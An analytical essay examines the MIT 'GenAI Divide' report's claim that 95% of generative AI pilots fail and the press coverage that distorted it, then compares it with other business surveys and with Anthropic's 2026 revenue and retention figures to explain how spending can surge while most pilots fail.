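If nobody at an organization had mentioned a marked and sustained effect from a tool, *The GenAI Divide* counted that tool as having "no measurable P&L impact". It describes the same result as "zero return" elsewhere in the summary and as failure on a later page. Yet a company can gain from a tool without being able to measure the gain. In an interview, a head of procurement at a large drug company asked how to justify a tool that helped the team work faster but would neither raise revenue directly nor reduce any cost the company measured. *The GenAI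 Divide* quotes this person at length and discusses the difficulty of measurement, but doesn't account for that difficulty in its headline finding.

Estrada's headline described pilots as "failing". That went beyond the chart but not far beyond the report's summary, which also refers to pilots. In the article, she wrote that most pilots had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. She also wrote that the successful 5% achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", which neither of the report's definitions requires.

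Other outlets then dropped more of the qualifications. Sanders collected several of their headlines from the following week in *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines*. Forbes wrote that 95% of "enterprise AI" was failing, without limiting the claim to pilots or to generative AI, and Axios wrote that 95% of companies were getting zero returns from their AI investments. These broader claims covered software that the researchers had never asked about, such as the older machine-learning systems that banks use to detect fraud.

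The press also gave the wrong sample size. Estrada wrote that the researchers had interviewed 150 leaders and surveyed 350 employees, and her Fortune colleague Kahn (2025) repeated both numbers three days later in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*. The figures in the report are 52 organizations and 153 leaders.

It isn't clear where the larger numbers came from. Wiblin's theory is that journalists couldn't check them because the report wasn't publicly available and the link led to a form asking readers to explain their interest before they could get a copy. Werbach filled in the form, received nothing and eventually found the report attached to a LinkedIn post. But lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because Estrada quotes the report word for word and had interviewed its lead author, Aditya Challapally. By August 19, Virtualization Review's *MIT Report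 Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* had the correct sample sizes and directed readers to a copy on GitHub. Estrada's 150 leaders may be a garbled version of the 153 who answered the survey, but nothing in the report resembles a survey of 350 employees. She may have been working from a different draft.

### Chatbots and unofficial use

Unofficial use, often called shadow AI, is employees' use of personal AI accounts for work, outside any company project. Challapally and colleagues found that only 40% of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, while workers at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. Many of these workers did so several times a day. Fortune (2025) ran a separate article about the finding on August 19.

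The 90% figure is the share of companies where at least one worker in the sample used AI tools personally. The report's chart mislabels it as a share of employees, and the summary published with Wiblin's podcast contains the same mistake. Elsewhere, the report puts the share of knowledge workers who use AI tools personally at just over 40%, less than half of what the chart suggests.

One interviewee, a corporate lawyer, worked at a firm that had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool. She found its summaries rigid and regularly drafted in ChatGPT instead. She thought ChatGPT gave consistently better results, although the tool's vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. Her firm would look like a failure in a count of custom tools, even though she was using AI for part of the same work.

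But she didn't trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts, because it forgot what her clients preferred and repeated mistakes she had already corrected. When the researchers asked people whether they would assign work to AI or to a junior colleague, 70% chose AI for quick tasks such as e-mails and summaries, while 90% chose the colleague for complex projects such as those lasting several weeks.

### Bought and in-house tools

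The report includes some successes. The best organizations saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing, and cut their spending on outside creative agencies by 30%. According to the report, these gains came without large staff cuts. Returns are unusually easy to find when a company cancels an outsourcing contract, because it no longer has to pay the contractor.

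*The GenAI Divide* also advises companies to buy tools from specialist vendors instead of building their own. It reports that bought tools reached deployment about 67% of the time and in-house tools about 33%. Estrada and Kahn both reported that in-house projects succeeded a third as often as bought tools, but 33% is about half of 67%.

Neither version fits the rest of the report. If bought tools succeeded 67% of the time and in-house tools 33%, the combined success rate would be between 33% and 67%. That is higher than the chart's 25% for custom tools and far higher than 5%. A looser meaning of "deployment" could explain some of the gap, but a more basic problem is that the report lacks the totals needed to calculate a success rate. It says that in-house projects far outnumbered bought ones, but that it has no precise data on the total number of either.

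A table accompanying the report's next argument gives 66% and 33% as shares of all deployments, which can be calculated without the totals. Two bought deployments and one built in-house would produce those percentages. The report doesn't give the counts, but the 5% probably represents two or three organizations, so the figures could have come from just three deployments. The report warns that firms that buy tools may simply be better at this kind of project, so buying did not necessarily make the difference.

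### The "learning gap"

Challapally and colleagues blame the disappointing results on a "learning gap", by which they mean mainly that most of the tools don't retain feedback, adapt to their context or improve over time. They write that the tools also fit badly into the way people already work. Users complained that they had to explain the same background in every session and that the tools broke down in unusual cases.

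Press coverage attributed the learning gap to the software's customers rather than the software. Estrada extended it to organizations, and Kahn wrote that people and organizations did not understand how to use AI properly. The report gives some support for this, calling organizational design the dominant barrier in one passage. But forecasters who cite the learning gap need to say whether they mean tools that can't remember corrections or managers who can't redesign processes, because these are different obstacles.

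The researchers asked executives and users at the 52 organizations to rate how often they ran into various obstacles, and the ratings don't clearly support either diagnosis. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first, and concern about the quality of the model's output came second. The report nevertheless lists model quality among the "myths" about what is holding AI back. The argument is that the same people are happy with ChatGPT, so the models must be good enough. The lawyer's experience fits that argument for first drafts but counts against it for sensitive contracts.

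### The authors' interests and the critics'

They propose agentic AI as the remedy, meaning systems that keep a memory, learn from feedback and carry out whole processes by themselves. They name NANDA among the frameworks that will determine which vendors succeed, and warn buyers that time to choose a vendor is quickly running out. Wiblin objects that all four authors were developing or selling this kind of technology, and that the report has no conflict-of-interest statement beyond a note that the views are the authors' own.

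The MIT name made the report look more independent than it was. Two of the four authors, Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari, belonged to a research group at the Media Lab, according to *How “95%” escaped into the world*, from the newsletter Exponential View. A third, Challapally, worked at Microsoft and contributed to NANDA's research, and Wiblin describes the fourth as a startup founder. Chari is also the only reviewer named in the report.

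Kahn also raised NANDA's possible incentive but saw no sign that the team had skewed its results. Werbach guessed that the authors had done their best without understanding academic standards or how people would interpret their conclusions. The incentive seems more relevant to the report's remedy than to its low success rate. A seller of AI agents would like companies to believe that their current tools fail for lack of memory, but would gain little from a headline that discourages them from using AI.

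Some of the critics have interests too. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, was building a database of corporate AI case studies, and he cites more than 130 of them in which companies reported gains. He admits that the collection leans towards successes but still concludes that a 95% failure rate is impossible. That doesn't follow, because 130 successes are compatible with almost any failure rate if thousands of companies have tried. Sanders, who calls himself a champion of AI, writes that the report never mentions agents, when in fact it recommends them repeatedly.

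Werbach's criticism holds up best, partly because he claims less. He points out that the report's failure to show that most deployments fail doesn't mean they succeed, and he sees good reason to wonder whether returns will justify the investment.

The age of the evidence also limits its use, at least for forecasting AGI. Pilots that began in 2024 ran on that year's models, and Wiblin finds it remarkable that a quarter of the organizations succeeded with them. The research ended months before use of coding agents grew rapidly in late 2025. Even a perfect count from that period would be weak evidence of what companies could get from the models of late 2026.

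Werbach called on Project NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. Exponential View later asked the authors and MIT for comment. The report includes a partial defence, a note describing the chart's figures as "directionally accurate" and warning that organizations may define success differently. Werbach argues that 95% of organizations getting zero return is a specific factual claim, so it can't be merely directional. NANDA doesn't appear to have published the underlying data or a follow-up in 2026, so there is no way to tell whether the same organizations did better with newer models.

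### The share-price fall of August 2025

On August 19, the day after Estrada's article, the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 1.4%, its largest one-day drop in three weeks, and the broader S&P 500 fell 0.7%. The chip designers Arm and AMD and the software company Oracle each lost 5% or more, according to a market note in Fortune (2025). Reporters also blamed Altman's warning about a bubble, but Kahn points out that Altman had been talking about privately held start-ups, and the people selling Nvidia and Palantir didn't own shares in those.

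Investors also had other concerns. Jerome Powell, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, was due to speak on August 22, and traders were waiting for hints about interest rates. Demand for options that pay out in a crash had pushed one measure of their price to a three-year high, according to FXStreet (2025). Palantir, which fell furthest, had also come under renewed attack from Citron Research, which argued that its shares were overpriced (Particle.news, *AI Stocks Slide Again as Palantir Leads Declines and Fed Focus Intensifies*). Steve Sosnick, a strategist at Interactive Brokers, wasn't surprised by the scale of the losses. Tairov quotes him as saying that many of the falling shares had been highly sought after, so selling could become disorderly once it started.

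The timing also suggests that the report was at most one cause of the decline. By August 20 the S&P 500 had fallen for four trading days in a row, so the decline began on Friday, August 15, before Estrada's article appeared the following Monday. Nvidia fell by as much as 3.9% during trading on August 20 but recovered almost all of it by the close.

Kahn thought investors were looking for reasons to sell. In 2023 the consulting firm Capgemini had found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and investors had not reacted.

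## What other surveys of firms found

Larger surveys can partly make up for the MIT report's small sample. Between late 2023 and mid-2026, consultancies, academics and research firms asked thousands of managers what AI had done for their companies. In the most positive survey, 74% of managers reported a positive return. In one of the most negative, 56% of chief executives reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs. No survey found a share without a return close to the MIT report's 95%, although some found that large gains were about as rare as the remaining 5% in that report.

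### Effects on the whole company

McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, surveys companies about it every year. In 2025, 1,993 people responded between June 25 and July 29, according to McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale*. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported that 39% of them said AI had affected their company's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, roughly operating profit). Most of that 39% described the effect as small, according to IT Brief UK.

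For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) repeated the survey with 1,719 people in 97 countries between May 4 and June 8, 2026. This time 37% attributed at least some EBIT to AI. The two-point difference is within sampling error, so they reasonably call the result unchanged. Yet companies were using AI more. At companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share of respondents whose employer was scaling AI agents, or taking them beyond trials, rose from 27% to 40%. At smaller companies it stayed at about 22%.

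This is more useful to forecasters than the MIT report because it reflects newer models. The share could stay at 37% even if companies' gains grew, since a company whose gain from AI rose from 1% of EBIT to 4% would count once in each year. But large gains don't seem to have become more common either. McKinsey's "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and describe its value as significant, made up about 6% of respondents in both years.

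McKinsey's survey counts individual respondents rather than companies. The 2026 respondents who used AI in their own work included 654 top executives but also 195 employees with no managerial role, many of whom would presumably have to guess at their employer's EBIT. The 37% also covers companies of every size, so it could hide an improvement at the large ones that were scaling agents. Agents that companies rolled out in early 2026 also had little time to affect profits by May.

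Some respondents who saw no effect on company-wide profit saw one in a particular department. Among respondents whose companies used AI in supply-chain management, 41% reported lower costs there, mostly by 10% or less. Savings of that size are hard to detect in company-wide figures. If a department makes up 4% of a company's costs and AI cuts its spending by 5%, total costs fall by 0.2%, which a small rise in fuel prices could offset.

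PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, put a similar question to 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories in the autumn of 2025. In PwC's *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI* (2026), 30% said that AI had increased their company's revenue over the previous 12 months, 26% said that it had reduced costs, and 12% reported both. Most of the 56% who reported neither benefit saw no change in revenue or costs, but 22% of all the chief executives said that AI had increased their costs.

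The other 44% reported at least one benefit. Just under one in ten of all the chief executives reported both higher revenue and higher costs, so their profits may or may not have risen. Without that group, about 35% reported a fairly clear gain, close to the 37% to 39% in McKinsey's surveys. The respondents and questions differed, but both sources suggest that a little over a third of companies could see some financial benefit from AI.

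### Why the Wharton survey was so positive

The 74% comes from *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025), a joint study by the Wharton business school and the consultancy GBK Collective. Only 3% of the 801 senior decision-makers surveyed reported a negative return on generative AI. The study came out in October 2025, but the survey ran from June 26 to July 11, within the same five weeks as McKinsey's, so timing can't explain why the 74% is almost twice McKinsey's 39%.

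The sample may explain some of the difference. Korst and Puntoni surveyed only US companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than $50 million in revenue, many of which spent heavily on AI. But size alone would make the results less positive, because the largest companies were the least positive. At those with at least $2 billion in revenue, 57% of respondents reported a positive return and a quarter said it was too early to tell.

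The survey's wording probably matters more. Korst and Puntoni asked for the return to date "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership", which lets respondents report hearsay. The highest rating they offered, a "significantly positive" return, could mean "clear financial returns or major operational improvements". The hypothetical freight company's customs tool could qualify solely because it made clerks faster.

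Most respondents said that their companies measured the return formally, but the companies measured different things. Among the 748 respondents whose companies measured it in some way, 46% said their companies tracked profits or losses from generative AI, and 47% said they tracked employees' engagement or productivity, for example through clicks or hours of use. These figures imply that at least 31% of all respondents reported a positive return at a company that didn't track profits from generative AI.

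Senior people were also more enthusiastic, with 81% of vice-presidents and above seeing a positive return, compared with 69% of managers and directors. Seniority can't fully explain the positive results, since PwC surveyed only chief executives and got much gloomier answers. But PwC asked them about revenue and costs, so their answers had less room to reflect a general impression that things are going well.

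Korst is a partner at GBK Collective and the founder of an AI consultancy, so he has a commercial interest in companies' enthusiasm for AI. McKinsey and PwC, as consultancies, benefit if clients believe that AI pays off for a few companies and that the rest need help to catch up. Both firms describe such a group and list practices that set it apart. McKinsey calls its group high performers, and PwC calls its group, which has higher revenue and lower costs, the "vanguard". The practices may help, but McKinsey's comparison rests on only 92 high performers, and successful companies may simply be better run. The flat 37% is harder to dismiss as marketing, because it is awkward for a firm that has spent years advising companies on AI.

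### Abandoned projects

Another widely repeated number comes from S&P Global Market Intelligence, which sells business data and research. It asked 1,006 professionals in North America and Europe what percentage of AI proofs of concept (early trials of whether an idea works) their organization abandoned before production. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports that 42% of companies abandoned most of these projects, up from 17% a year earlier. The average company abandoned 46%.

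S&P Global collected the answers behind the 17% figure in late 2023 and those behind the 42% figure in October and November 2024. Lazzaro (2025), in *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail*, gave later dates, describing a rise from 17% in 2024 to 42% "so far this year". Johnston (2025), in *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes*, had already published the 42% on January 13, 2025. Sneider (2026) later called it a "42% abandonment rate", which sounds like a share of projects, but it is a share of companies.

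Counting companies that pass a threshold can also exaggerate a change. A company that goes from abandoning 49% of its projects to 51% crosses the threshold, although it has hardly changed. The abandonment rate can also rise while the number of successful projects grows. If a company tries five ideas and drops one, then tries 20 the next year and drops ten, its abandonment rate rises from 20% to 50%, but the number of surviving projects rises from four to ten. Something like this may have happened in 2024. The share of organizations with generative AI in production rose from 41% to 60% over the same period. S&P Global (2025) blamed the abandoned projects on the rush to adopt AI and noted that the abandonment rate had previously been falling.

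For its 2026 edition, S&P Global changed its question to ask about the state of AI projects that companies had started in the previous 12 months. De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026) report in *The AI and labor landscape 2026* that on average 37% were live and delivering value. Companies had terminated another 26%, according to S&P Global (2026). More than a third of the projects were still somewhere in between, so these figures don't show that abandonment fell from 46% to 26%. If those projects eventually succeed and fail in the same proportions as the rest, companies will end up terminating about 41%, which is much closer to the earlier 46%, though the two questions still differ.

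BCG, another consultancy that sells AI advice, surveyed 1,250 respondents for a September 2025 report. According to Sneider, 60% of companies got no material value from AI and 5% got substantial value at scale. IBM, which sells AI software as well as advice, surveyed 2,000 chief executives earlier that year. They said only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the return they expected.

### How the question changes the answer

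| Survey | Who answered | Question | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2025 | 1,993 people at all levels | Has AI affected the company's EBIT? | Respondents | 39% reported an effect |
| McKinsey, 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels | Has AI contributed to the company's EBIT? | Respondents | 37% reported a contribution; about 6% were high performers |
| Wharton and GBK, 2025 | 801 decision-makers at large US companies | What has the return on generative AI been so far? | Respondents | 74% positive |
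| PwC, 2025 | 4,454 chief executives | How did AI affect revenue and costs in the past year? | Companies | 56% had neither higher revenue nor lower costs |
| S&P Global, late 2024 | 1,006 IT and business professionals | What share of AI proofs of concept does the organization abandon? | Companies and projects | 42% of companies abandoned most; the average was 46% of projects |
| S&P Global, 2026 edition | About 1,000 people at organizations investing in AI | What became of AI projects from the past year? | Projects | 37% live and delivering value; 26% terminated |
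| BCG, 2025 | 1,250 respondents | How much value has AI produced? | Companies | 60% no material value; 5% substantial value at scale |
| IBM, 2025 | 2,000 chief executives | Did AI initiatives deliver the expected return? | Initiatives | 25% did |

The rows of this table differ in both how the questions were worded and who answered them. Comparing several answers from the same survey is more revealing, because it shows how much a headline figure depends on which question is chosen. In late 2024, 76% of S&P Global's respondents said that generative AI had helped with their revenue goals, 54% reported a "strong positive impact" on at least one of seven objectives, such as efficiency or customer satisfaction, and 19% reported one on most of the seven.

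McKinsey's respondents were also less positive when the questions were stricter. In 2025, 64% said AI was enabling innovation, while 39% saw an effect on earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT). The EBIT question is stricter because it requires a measurable return for the whole company, whereas a good demonstration can convince a manager that AI is enabling innovation.

Questions about expected returns are harder to interpret, because the answer depends partly on what people expected. An initiative that cost $1 million and saved $4 million would fall short in IBM's survey if it had promised to save $10 million, even though it saved four times its cost. Some answers are also forecasts. De Lima and colleagues report that 46% of recent AI projects were on track to earn a positive return within 12 months of launch, which excludes any that would take longer. The figure was 43% among energy companies,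 yet S&P Global found that few of them thought their projects had underperformed against their objectives.

BCG's 5% and McKinsey's 6% are close to the 5% in the MIT report, and they support the idea that big gains from AI were rare. But both surveys also found a middle group that the MIT headline leaves out. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, another 31% of respondents reported some contribution to EBIT without qualifying as high performers, and 35% of BCG's companies fell between no material value and substantial value at scale. PwC's survey is probably the best evidence that the typical company had no financial gain to report by late 2025, but this was true of only a little over half of companies, far fewer than the MIT report's 95%.

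### The Census Bureau's adoption figures

The US Census Bureau, which doesn't sell AI or advice, runs a much larger survey of American businesses. Every two weeks it asks some of them whether they have recently used AI, but the survey doesn't measure their returns from it.

Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A dentist who used a chatbot to write a job advertisement could reasonably have answered no. The bureau then asked about AI use in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from roughly 10% to about 18%. The jump is weak evidence of new use, because the dentist could have changed her answer without changing anything she did. A chart that joins the two series would make adoption appear to nearly double within weeks.

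On the new question alone, adoption rose steadily from about 18% to 22% over the eight months to July 2026, an increase of about a fifth. That is still far below the level in McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function.

The two figures don't really conflict. The Census Bureau gives a two-person plumbing business the same weight as a national supermarket chain, and most American businesses are small. In McKinsey's survey, 36% of respondents worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. People interested in AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. McKinsey has also changed its definition of adoption several times. In 2017 it required a company to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale, but regular use in one function is now enough.

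### How often earlier technology projects failed

A high failure rate for AI would mean less if companies had always failed this often with new software. The best-known figures on earlier projects come from the Standish Group, a research firm that began publishing them in 1994. In its first report, companies had cancelled 31% of their software projects. Another 53% were late, over budget or missing promised features, and 16% succeeded. In later editions, roughly a fifth of projects failed outright and about 30% succeeded.

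Standish compares a project with its original plan and doesn't measure how much money it saves. A payroll system that arrived a year late would not count as a success even if it saved millions. In 2010 the computer scientists Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef showed that this makes the figures depend heavily on how companies make their forecasts. A manager can raise the success rate by asking for twice the time and money the job needs. Standish has also kept its data private, so outsiders can't check the sample.

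The evidence on failure rates for data projects is even weaker. In 2017 an analyst at the research firm Gartner said the firm's earlier estimate that 60% of big-data projects fail was too low, and put the rate at about 85%. No published count of projects supports that estimate. For AI, Sneider repeats a claim from the research organization RAND that more than 80% of projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. RAND attributed the 80% to "some estimates". For its own study, RAND interviewed data scientists and engineers about why projects fail, and didn't measure how many do.

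The claim that AI projects fail twice as often as other IT projects also depends on what counts as failure for the other projects. If 80% of AI projects fail, about 40% of other IT projects would have to fail for the claim to hold. But by Standish's strict standard, 84% of software projects fell short in 1994, so AI would look no worse than ordinary software did that year.

Cancellation is easier to define, and the cancellation rates are at least in the same range. Companies had cancelled 31% of software projects in Standish's first survey and 26% of recent AI projects in S&P Global's latest, though they will presumably cancel more of the AI projects. In late 2024, companies reported abandoning 46% of AI proofs of concept, but a proof of concept is a cheap early test, and a company may run several to choose one. S&P Global's earlier survey is a better comparison because it used the same question.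 By that measure, AI projects did become more likely to fail between late 2023 and late 2024, as companies hurried to adopt generative AI.

None of these older figures measures an effect on profit, so they give no base rate for McKinsey's 37% or the MIT report's 95%. A forecaster can't tell from them whether generative AI is paying off more slowly than databases or online shopping did at the same age.

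## How revenue can soar while most pilots fail

Anthropic gets most of its revenue from a small fraction of its customers, and the customers who were already paying a year ago now spend, as a group, about nine times as much. Surveys that count companies can't show this, because a firm that gave up after a month and a firm that spends $1 billion a year each count once.

### Who pays Anthropic

In the twelve months to September 30, 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue, up from just over 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). More than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. The 11,900 accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of the company's revenue, according to Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a profile for investors. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers,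 who paid an average of about $230 each, close to the price of a year of Claude Pro, the basic personal subscription, at $20 a month.

The 11,900 customers paid an average of $2.2 million each, but a few paid far more. Anthropic's five largest customers, which it doesn't name, provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. In 2025, its two largest customers each provided 12% of revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

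Anthropic's dependence on its biggest customers seems to be falling. Sacra puts the top five customers' share of third-quarter revenue at 21%, which implies about 29% in the first half of the year if they were the same five companies throughout. All other customers would then have paid about $13.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $11.5 billion in the previous two quarters combined, so a few huge accounts can't explain the growth.

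More than half of the Fortune 500 and more than 30% of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, each spend more than $100,000 a year. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could spend that much on a pilot alone, so many of them may still be experimenting. Thirty percent of the Global 2000 is 600 companies, or about one in twenty of the 11,900 customers that spend this much. Most of the others are presumably smaller or privately owned.

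### What 900% retention means

Net revenue retention is what last year's customers spend now, as a percentage of what they spent then. Anthropic reported about 900% as of September 30, 2026. The software company Snowflake had about 150% when it went public, according to Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history* (2026).

The finance newsletter OnlyCFO reproduces Anthropic's definition. Anthropic takes every customer who paid it at least $1 between July and September 2025, and divides the total they paid in the same months of 2026 by the total they paid in that 2025 period. Customers who left count as zero in 2026. Anthropic excludes people on its personal Pro and Max plans because, it says, a fixed price can't show whether a customer is using more.

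This allows an estimate of how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers it already had. Total revenue was $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports $789 million in revenue from subscriptions of all kinds for 2025, which was 17% of that year's total. If the share was similar in the third quarter, the customers in the calculation spent between $1.15 billion and $1.38 billion. Nine times that is $10.3 billion to $12.4 billion, or 61% to 73% of the $16.96 billion that Anthropic recognized a year later.

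Protos complains that Anthropic adapted the definition to suit itself. The $1 threshold does make the result look better. A firm that opened an account in late September 2025 and spent $500 on tests counts as an existing customer. If it spent $5 million the following summer, the $5 million goes in the numerator and the $500 in the denominator. Some of the 900% is therefore what most people would call new business. Protos also points out that excluding Pro and Max subscribers hides how many of them cancel.

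Retention also doesn't measure how many business customers left. Suppose ten firms each spend $100 one year. Retention is 900% whether all ten spend $900 the next year or nine quit and the tenth spends $9,000. OnlyCFO makes a similar point in recommending medians over averages, since a median would show what the typical customer did.

### An example with a 95% failure rate

Suppose 1,000 new firms try an AI company's product every year, each spending $100,000 on a pilot. The pilot fails at 950 of them, and they stop paying. The other 50 each spend $5 million the next year and $25 million the year after.

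| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new firms at $100,000 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 50 firms in their second year at $5 million | none | $250 million | $250 million |
| 50 firms in their third year at $25 million | none | none | $1,250 million |
| Seller's revenue | $100 million | $350 million | $1,600 million |
| Share of pilots that fail | 95% | 95% | 95% |

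The seller's revenue grows 3.5-fold and then 4.6-fold, while a researcher who surveys the firms that ran pilots finds a 95% failure rate every year. In the third year, the failed pilots bring in $95 million, or 6% of revenue. Net revenue retention that year is about 430%, even though 950 of the previous year's 1,050 customers have left.

Something like this may have happened between McKinsey's last two surveys. In mid-2026, 37% of respondents reported an effect on operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Meanwhile, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose almost 15-fold, from $787 million (The Tribune, 2026) to $11.56 billion. Both results make sense if the companies that already gained from AI in 2025 were the ones that expanded their use of it. But McKinsey didn't publish what each company spent, so some of the heaviest spenders may be among the 63% who reported no effect.

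The example also shows how revenue growth can slow without any change in the failure rate. If each successful firm's spending levels off at $25 million a year, revenue reaches $2.85 billion in the fourth year and $4.1 billion in the fifth, so growth falls to 78% and then 44%. Revenue can keep growing at the earlier pace only if successful firms keep finding new uses or fewer pilots fail. If 90% of pilots had failed from the start, third-year revenue would have been $3.1 billion.

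### The rise of coding agents

Few products could raise a customer's spending from $100,000 to $25 million in two years. Anthropic's best candidate is Claude Code, the coding agent it launched in February 2025. OpenAI released one version of its own agent, Codex, in April and another in May, according to Sacra.

Anthropic had revenue of $376 million in the quarter when it launched Claude Code and 30 times as much in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Not all of that came from coding. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts Claude Code's revenue run rate in February 2026 at more than $2.5 billion and the whole company's at $14 billion. Claude Code's share was therefore about 18%, but that excludes programmers who use Claude through other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor.

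Spending per person shows the difference more clearly. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan pay an average of less than $75 a month for each user who doesn't code with Claude, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The top 5% of Claude Code users by spending cost about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. The multiple comes from *Anthropic 高付费客户超 1.19 万家，净收入留存率达 900%* (IT之家, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The article calls the top 5% customers, but the $75 makes sense only as a figure for individual users. The multiple compares the highest-spending coders with average non-coders, so the gap for a typical programmer must be smaller.

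Even $1,500 a month may be a reasonable price. If a programmer costs an employer $15,000 a month, the agent pays for itself once it makes that programmer 10% more productive.

Anthropic uses its own product heavily. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. That doesn't mean 45 times as much useful work, because a programmer can improve a product by deleting code, and an agent can easily write 500 lines where 50 would do.

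### Why software came first

Programmers can often test an agent's work automatically. The hypothetical freight company's clerks had to check all 500 customs declarations because nobody could tell which ten were wrong. A software team runs a set of tests after every change, so when an agent breaks something, a test often fails within minutes and the agent can try again before a person gets involved. Tests miss some problems, such as slow or insecure code, but they remove much of the checking that cancelled out the benefit of the customs tool.

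Programmers also tend to choose their own tools. A programmer can install a coding agent, try it on a weeks-old bug, and know within hours whether it helps. The freight company's clerks had to wait for a manager to choose a vendor and sign a contract.

Anthropic's revenue can also grow very quickly without any new customers as existing ones hand over longer jobs, because it bills most business use by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Opus 5.5, its model for complex work, costs $4 per million tokens that it reads and $20 per million that it writes. If a clerk pastes in a letter of 1,000 tokens and gets a reply of 500, the cost is 1.4 cents. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault, the agent reads through the code repeatedly, makes changes and runs the tests. Reading 2 million tokens and writing 100,000 would cost $10, as much as about 700 letters, though Anthropic's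 discount for text that a model has already read would reduce this. At $10 each, seven or eight such jobs every working day come to about $1,500 a month.

These advantages don't explain why sales took off when they did, since programmers already had tests and a free choice of tools in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold around the release of Opus 4.5. Suppose, for example, that each successful attempt saves a programmer an hour and each failed one wastes an hour. An agent that succeeds 45% of the time wastes more time than it saves, while one that succeeds 55% of the time is worth paying for. A modest improvement in the model could then win over thousands of teams within a few months.

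The timing fits the jump in Anthropic's revenue growth at the start of 2026. By April, more than 1,000 businesses were spending over $1 million a year on Claude, a number that had doubled in less than two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026). OpenAI's figures fit less well. Its run rate rose only from about $21 billion to $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, although Codex had been available for most of a year. Claude may have crossed the threshold before Codex did, or Anthropic may have taken some of its new revenue from OpenAI. OpenAI's run rate passed $40 billion by August, which fits the first explanation better.

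Growth of this kind is a stack of S-curves, according to You and Bye, in which each new product spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Another curve could start when agents can take on large software projects, or when they become as useful in other office work as they are in coding.

Customers may be starting to use Claude for more than software development, but the evidence is weak. According to Financial Express, more than half of the customers spending over $100,000 used both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. Claude Code is one of those applications, so a company could be in this group while using Claude only for software development.

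### Buyers and benefits that surveys miss

Surveys of companies leave out people who buy AI for themselves. OpenAI's roughly 100 million paying ChatGPT customers would bring in $24 billion a year, about half of the company's run rate, if each paid $20 a month. At Anthropic, subscriptions, including those companies buy for their staff, provided only 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so consumers can't be the main reason for its growth.

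Unofficial use also adds revenue without counting as a corporate AI project. When an accountant pays for Claude Pro herself and uses it to draft letters to clients, Anthropic collects $20 a month while her employer truthfully reports that it has no AI project. The firm may benefit more than it would from an official pilot, since it pays nothing. But personal plans are part of the same 21%, so this can't account for much of Anthropic's revenue either, though it could account for more of OpenAI's.

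Delays probably matter more. A company pays for AI from the first month, but it may need a year to reorganize a department around it and see the effect on profits. When spending grows this quickly, most of it is recent. Customers paid Anthropic about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, $28.5 billion of it in the last six months. So about 80% of the spending had less time to produce results than the MIT report allowed its pilots. Customers hadn't yet spent most of the $35 billion when McKinsey's second survey closed on June 8.

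That could explain why returns haven't caught up with spending, but it would be a poor explanation if the figure in the next survey were also 37%.

### Spending that brings the buyer nothing

Revenue could also soar because customers are wasting money, and by June 2026 some of them suspected they were. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an early Anthropic investor who thought companies were starting to realize how much they spent on Claude. OpenAI's Sam Altman called worry about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

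Axios also repeats a consultant's story about a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Anthropic's run rate was a little over $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May, so its total sales were between $2.5 billion and $4 billion a month. The client's bill would have been at least an eighth of that, or a larger share in an earlier month. The story could be true, since the largest customers pay well over $1 billion a year, but a secondhand account of an unnamed client's bill is weak evidence. If it did happen, a refund seems likely.

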